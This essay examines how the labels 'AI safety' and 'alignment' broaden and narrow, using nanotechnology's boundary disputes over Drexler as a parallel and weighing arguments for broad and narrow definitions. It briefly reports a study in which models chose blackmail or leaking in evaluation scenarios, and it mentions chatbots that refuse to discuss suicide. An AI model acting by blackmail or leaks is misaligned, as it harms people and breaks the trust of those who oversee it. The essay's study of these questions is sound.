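Ren and his co-authors chose these examples from 2023 and 2024 to support their argument, so the examples aren't a fair sample of what companies do now. But the problem with BBQ has continued. Desai and colleagues report that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. They found that it correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who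 is strong. It might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly and misses that the text doesn't give the answer.

A company could make its claims easier to judge by comparing a new model with others of similar capability. Suppose the new model scores 85 on a truthfulness benchmark, up from 75 for its predecessor, while equally capable models average 84. The ten-point gain is good for users, but only one point of it might reflect work the company did specifically for safety. Ren and colleagues doubt that voluntary rules for such comparisons will last. Early work on robustness in image recognition adjusted scores for general ability, but later work gradually returned to measures that rose with it.

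These comparisons could also make companies look good. In Wang and colleagues' study, models from different companies with similar capability scores had different safety scores. OpenAI's o3-mini chose blackmail or leaking in 1% of its decisions, and Mistral-Large did so in 85%. Capability alone is unlikely to explain this gap, since o3-mini was much better than Mistral-Large at science questions and the more capable models in that group tended to behave worse.

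## How fields defend or replace a label, and what breadth costs

When a name spreads further than its first users wanted, they can try to keep newcomers out or choose another name. Keeping people out doesn't always favour whoever came first. Eric Drexler, who made the word "nanotechnology" famous, ended up outside the field.

Sociologists use the term "boundary-work" for efforts to settle who and what belongs to a field. Thomas Gieryn's 1983 article was about how scientists separate science from non-science, but researchers also argue about whose work counts as nanotechnology or AI safety. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) describes this as a highly political process that affects funding, legislation and public support.

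### How Drexler lost "nanotechnology"

Eric Drexler saw molecular manufacturing, or building products atom by atom, as the point of nanotechnology. From 1986 his Foresight Institute held conferences about it and attracted a following. Richard Smalley, the chemist who later asked Congress for someone to champion nanotechnology, went to some of the meetings and acknowledged that Drexler's vision had inspired him.

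In 2000 the US government's initiative turned the label into a major source of money, and it began to matter who could use it. Rip and Voß write that the new mainstream had to exclude Drexler's futuristic project, and that it became common to call molecular manufacturing "science fiction". Smalley had become a critic by then, and in the 1 December 2003 issue of *Chemical and Engineering News* he and Drexler debated whether the idea was feasible. Drexler did boundary-work too, calling the mainstream research "superficial" and his own "deep" nanotechnology, but by Rip and Voß's account he lost.

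Calling an idea "science fiction" does more damage than calling it wrong, because scientists can then dismiss it without refuting it. A 2004 commentary in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, complained that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas since he first explained them rigorously a dozen years earlier. The commentary was sympathetic to Drexler, and its complaint leaves the burden of proof with his critics, although someone who proposes a new kind of machine normally has to show that it can work.

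Money only partly explains why people turned against Drexler. Gary Stix, a staff writer for *Scientific American*, published a very critical article about Drexler's plans in 1996, four years before the initiative. But the initiative gave critics another reason to object, because a chemist with a nanotechnology grant could now suffer if politicians connected her work with Drexler's stranger scenarios.

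Kaplan and Radin argue that journalists recruited Drexler and Smalley into a wider effort to reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed views. The controversy attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas. Someone who read only the debate might have thought nanotechnology had two camps, but Jones, the physicist who advised a funding agency, counted about a dozen fields.

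The mainstream couldn't separate itself from Drexler completely. Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against self-replicating machines*, find that popular movements prepare people for a scientific field by telling stories that make them receptive to new ideas. Scientists who then use those ideas open themselves to outside interference, which limits what boundary-work can do. For example, a scientist who has promised politicians an industrial revolution will find it hard to tell them that the frightening parts of the same story are irrelevant.

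The New Atlantis claims that politicians thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, not in "stain-free nano-pants". If this is true, Drexler's vision helped raise money for a field that then disowned him. But the claim is one commentator's impression, not a survey result.

### When a boundary widens and when it contracts

*Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) gives the most detailed account of how nanotechnology's boundary moved. Grodal followed five communities from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials were the core of the field, and scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers were on its periphery. She distinguishes a field's social boundary (roughly, who counts as a member) from its symbolic boundary (what the label means).

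At first the core communities widened both boundaries, because a larger field brought them more money and prestige. The money attracted peripheral communities, who claimed to be members too. Some of them stretched the label's meaning further to make the field grow, which brought in still more people. For instance, a consultant who sells reports on the nanotechnology market has a reason to count stain-resistant trousers as nanotechnology, because customers will pay more for a report on a bigger market. Eventually the expansion threatened the core communities' identity and their access to money, so they tried to narrow the field.

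If this account is right, the people who complain about dilution may have helped start it. Something similar may have happened with "AI safety". Krueger says that people worried about extinction chose a term that also covered car crashes, and that some of them later wanted a narrower one.

*Legitimating Nascent Collective Identities* (Wry, Lounsbury and Glynn, 2011) helps explain why a group would welcome newcomers and later regret it. A scientific movement looks more established to outsiders as it attracts scholars, articles, citations and grants. But when its members do very different things, outsiders find it harder to understand what the group is, which can reduce its legitimacy. Newcomers whose work is slightly different may therefore help the movement on balance when few have joined, but harm it once there are many.

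The core communities in Grodal's study disagreed about how to narrow the field. Drexler, a futurist, wanted a boundary around deep nanotechnology, but the boundary that prevailed excluded him and kept many of the scientists who had started on the periphery. The people with the money probably influenced the result more than the people who had used the word first.

The same could happen in AI. If a government decides that "AI safety" has become too broad, it may narrow the term to what the government needs, such as protection from cyberattacks, rather than to what MIRI meant by it in 2014. However, Grodal studied only nanotechnology, which was unusual in having a single government initiative that so many people wanted to join.

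### Policing, qualifying and renaming

Researchers who want to keep a label's meaning can insist on a definition. This works best for people who control something others want, like the Finnish funders who refused to count ordinary chemistry as nanoscience. Nobody has that kind of control over "alignment" or "AI safety".

A strict definition can also be too far from ordinary usage to catch on. Soares, following Yudkowsky, calls an advanced AI system "safe" if using it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He sets the standard this low because he thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting the risk down that far, and that anyone who managed it could probably reduce it much further. But this definition counts a machine with a 40% chance of killing more than a billion people as safe, which safety engineers are unlikely to accept.

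Fields can also add a qualifier, as in "intent alignment" and "AI existential safety". This keeps the familiar term, so newcomers can still find the work. But people leave the qualifier out. When "AI existential safety" becomes "AI safety" in conversation, the listener may think of self-driving cars, or even a website's rules against harassment.

Qualifiers are also ambiguous. Many people use "existential risk" to mean a risk of extinction, while others include anything that would make the future far worse than it could have been. "Catastrophic" could easily come to include accidents that kill dozens of people, and even "intent alignment" has already broadened.

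Some qualifiers don't narrow a label. Rip and Voß describe the more recent emphasis on "green nanotechnology" as a way to win back investors and the public after major innovations had been slow to arrive. People had also been debating the risks of nanotechnology as though it were one thing, so the European Commission began to write "nanosciences and nanotechnologies" in the plural to remind them that it was several.

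The third possibility is a new name, and the bluntest so far is "AI notkilleveryoneism". Someone has suggested renaming the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, with a variation on it. Part of the name's appeal is that it is ugly, so no company will want to use it to advertise a chatbot. It also gives readers an aim to check a paper against. But a doctoral student might hesitate to put it on a grant application, and a minister would probably not open an institute with that name. Taken literally, it also leaves out futures in which everybody survives but people no longer control their own lives.

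The more successful a replacement name is, the more likely unrelated work is to adopt it, as happened with the old name. A name that brings the original group the money, readers or respect it wants is also worth borrowing. Suppose a label covers 600 papers, of which 60 pursue the original aim, and the people who wrote those 60 move to a new name. At first, all the work under the new name pursues the original aim. If funders ignore the name, it may stay that way, but the group could shrink as its students take jobs elsewhere. If funders like the name, another 540 papers may adopt it, which would bring the original work back to 10% of the total.

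"Alignment" already went through much of this broadening once it became useful for selling language models. A group that drops its old label also loses any advantages that label has gained. For example, governments have founded AI safety institutes, and researchers who stop using the term may find it harder to get jobs there.

A new word for work on extinction risk will probably lose its precise meaning if it becomes popular while most people in AI don't worry about extinction. If most of them did, they would have less reason to use the word for something milder.

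Researchers can avoid some of these problems by naming their specific topic, such as supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Readers learn more from such a name than from "alignment". But specific names don't give people a shared purpose, and a funder who wants to reduce the risk of extinction still needs a name for the whole programme.

### The case for a broad label

Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't think changing the name would settle anything. They treat "AGI safety" as another name for AI safety, and say their argument applies to any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever people call it. The argument has two parts, one about explanation and one about reducing harm.

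First, serious and less serious harms often have the same causes. A chatbot's hate speech and its instructions for making bombs both come from the text it learned from. Someone who put these problems in different fields could miss the connection. Some possible catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar problems. For example, AI systems that spread misinformation during an election could, on a larger scale, undermine democracy until people permanently lost political power.

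In the second part of their argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Another considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They expect the first community to prevent the most harm, since it doesn't rule out any project in advance. They also think experts on present harms would have useful ideas about catastrophes.

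Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that a narrow label selects researchers partly by their beliefs. Two teams might run nearly the same experiments on a current chatbot, but only one might argue that the results will also apply to future machines. If AI safety is only about future catastrophes, only that team's paper counts. In practice, the people who add this argument will be those who already believe in the danger.

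Their definition does have limits. Research on who has a legitimate right to make decisions about AI, or on using AI to give people new kinds of political representation, needn't be about preventing harm. The definition also includes some of the field's oldest work. Defining AI safety as a branch of engineering would exclude theoretical arguments about whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, which were central for the people worried about superintelligence.

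Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that defining AI safety by existential risk may exclude people who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn those who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. They expect a more inclusive field to attract more support and funding, and to bring new perspectives on existential risk. They also point out that some problems, such as robustness to attack, matter for both present and future systems.

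Fearnley and Habli don't take a side overall, but they list two benefits of a wider meaning. One is that people assess risks more completely. Assessments of AI have often focused on technical matters such as data quality and ignored how people use a system. Considering many harms together can also reveal conflicts between them. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide will never give dangerous advice about it, but it may leave a desperate person with no one to talk to.

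The other benefit is clarity. When "safety" could mean many things, a developer making a safety case has to say which harms it covers and why they matter. This is a slightly odd advantage, since a clearer word would need less explanation. It is also mostly a hope, because Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that arguments about physical harm still dominate the literature on safety cases.

### The case for a narrow label

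Krueger argues in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that the many meanings of "alignment" make AI seem safer than it is. The word can mean that a system does what its operator intends, or that it acts according to a person's values. The first kind of alignment may be enough for a translation app, which only has to translate when someone asks. A system that acts on its own for months would have to share its owner's values closely, because the owner might not be able to take back control. Someone who hears that today's chatbots are "pretty aligned" could easily assume that the second kind of alignment is nearly solved as well.

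Krueger also separates alignment from assurance, which means being able to tell whether a system is aligned. He thinks assurance may be much harder, because developers train a system by trial and error and can't directly inspect its goals. When a company says that its model is aligned, he writes, it really means that the model seems to the company to be aligned. People who equate "solving alignment" with preventing catastrophe also overlook the possibility that even a perfectly aligned system might serve a company that cares only about profit.

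Krueger thinks all of these confusions make the situation look better than it is. That may well be true of "alignment", but vague labels can also make the situation look worse. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry about people who hear "AI safety" and think only of extinction. Such a person might be far more alarmed by an ordinary safety test of a chatbot than they should be.

A broad label also makes it easy to overestimate how much research addresses the original problem. By Silva and Oduro's count, only about 1% of safety papers covered the topics closest to catastrophe. Adding all the papers on supervising systems that people can't easily check brings the share to 6%, and adding everything on the inner workings of models brings it to 41%. Readers can disagree about which figure is best, but by any of them, a politician who assumed that every safety paper was about preventing catastrophe would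 overestimate the amount of that research.

The third complaint is that people get credit for work that doesn't address the original problem. The comparison of safety benchmarks with general capability gives this some support, since a company can raise its scores on many of the benchmarks just by building a more capable model. Fearnley and Habli add that if people don't separate safety from other good qualities, they will find it harder to see when improving one makes another worse.

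Fearnley and Habli also describe the worry that if safety includes every harm software can do, the people responsible for it may have too much to do, and nobody will know exactly what their job is. They warn that a concept this broad could become "operationally meaningless". They would keep some distinction between safety and ethics, even an imperfect one, partly because it helps establish who is responsible for what.

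### Does a broad label lead to better priorities?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's three communities are less helpful for choosing a label than they seem, because the first community ranks projects well by assumption. A community that can find the most useful projects will prevent a lot of harm. But a label only determines which projects people consider, and people still have to rank those projects, which can be very difficult.

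Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. The first would prevent 200 deaths from bad medical advice. The second would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by one in ten million, which would save 800 lives on average. If the reduction is instead one in a hundred million, the average is only 80. The better choice depends on a probability that nobody can measure, so telling the funder to judge both projects on their merits doesn't help much.

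Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that work on catastrophes would get a lower priority under their definition. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it wouldn't. This is unlikely to reassure people who think extinction is the main danger, because they would have to give up a label that protects their work and compete for money before judges who may doubt the work's value.

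The judges might also have a more innocent bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that exist. A committee that has to defend its decisions may prefer a project whose results it can check next year, even if every member takes the risk of extinction seriously.

Their argument also seems to assume that work is worse off outside the label. Researchers who study biased hiring software can get AI ethics funding instead, and the number of ethics papers grew almost fourfold between 2020 and 2025 even though Silva and Oduro didn't count them as safety. The assumption is more reasonable for politics. A government that holds an AI safety summit may not invite people whose work it doesn't consider safety, and it may not hold another summit for them.

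Defenders of a broad label can fairly reply that automatic priority for work on catastrophes protects even the bad work, since nobody has to show that it is more useful than the alternatives. A narrow label also doesn't prevent safetywashing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that if safety is only about future disasters, a company can talk about it constantly while resisting rules that would make its present products less harmful.

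To reduce confusion, Fearnley and Habli suggest that people should state what they mean by "safety". This would address most of Krueger's complaints without excluding anyone. But a vague word can be more useful to its user than a clear one. Researchers have less to gain from vagueness than a company's marketing department does, yet Dönmez and Falenska found that researchers' abstracts often leave it unclear what they want a model to do.

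Each side also blames the other for dividing the field. Fearnley and Habli report complaints about adding injustice to AI safety and about adding existential risk, so it is hard to see which definition would end the dispute. The two groups might be just as hostile if they had never shared a label, because they disagree about what is most likely to hurt people.

Most of these claims are plausible, but the evidence for them is very uneven.

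| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety research already covers many kinds of risk | Good, from reviews of published papers |
| A broader field attracts more funding | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh expect this but give no figures |
| Talk of extinction turns people against safety measures | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh raise it as a possibility |
| A broad definition leads to less harm | Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for it from imagined cases |
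| Totals exaggerate the work on the original problem | Good, but the size of the error depends on what counts |
| People get safety credit for general improvements | Good for benchmarks, with only a few examples from companies |
| Vague uses of "alignment" give false assurance | *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives reasons but no measurements |

The well-supported claims are mostly about what people have published and how they describe it. There is much less evidence for claims about how a definition affects funding, public opinion or actual harm, though these matter most for choosing between a broad label and a narrow one.

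### Did the original problem gain or lose?

A broader label can bring the original problem more money even if it reduces that problem's share of the funding. Suppose a field would have raised $5 million under a narrow label, all of it for the original problem, but raises $100 million under a broad one. The original problem gains if it gets more than 5% of the larger sum. Checking whether this happened in a real case requires an estimate of what the field would have raised under the narrow label, which nobody can observe.

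In nanotechnology, whether a broad label helped depends on whose problem counts as the original one. Surface scientists and chemists did well, since they got several years of generous funding for research that many of them already wanted to do. Breadth looks much worse if the original problem was Drexler's programme of molecular manufacturing. It is unclear how much public money, if any, went to that programme, but its exclusion from the mainstream can't have helped.

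Still, Drexler might have received little funding in any case. Critics were already attacking his ideas before the initiative began, and the government wouldn't necessarily have paid for molecular manufacturing even if "nanotechnology" had never come to cover products such as stain-resistant trousers. But he did lose the use of the word, so a student who wanted to work on his ideas after 2003 would have had to explain that she meant a different kind of nanotechnology from everyone else, and that it wasn't science fiction.

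Unlike Drexler, the people who first worried about superintelligence haven't been shut out by the institutions that adopted their label. Krueger, for example, became a research director at the British government's institute. The government might never have founded the institute for existential risk alone. But one appointment doesn't show how the institute spent its money.

Paper counts don't settle the question either. Agent foundations, the theoretical topic close to MIRI's 2014 agenda, hardly grew while the total number of papers under the safety label rose steeply. The broad label may not have helped that topic, or it may have kept it from shrinking. Research on supervising very capable systems has attracted more people, but chatbots made that problem more practical at the same time, and would have done so whatever the field was called.

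The effect of a broad label on researchers' careers is the least understood. Someone might join the field to make chatbots less offensive, learn about deceptive models from a colleague, and spend the rest of her career on them. A broad label might also lead someone who fears extinction to spend his career improving a company's chatbot, because that is where the jobs are and his employer calls the work alignment. It isn't clear which is more common. To find out, someone would have to follow individual researchers for years and ask what they worked on, who paid for it and why they changed topics.
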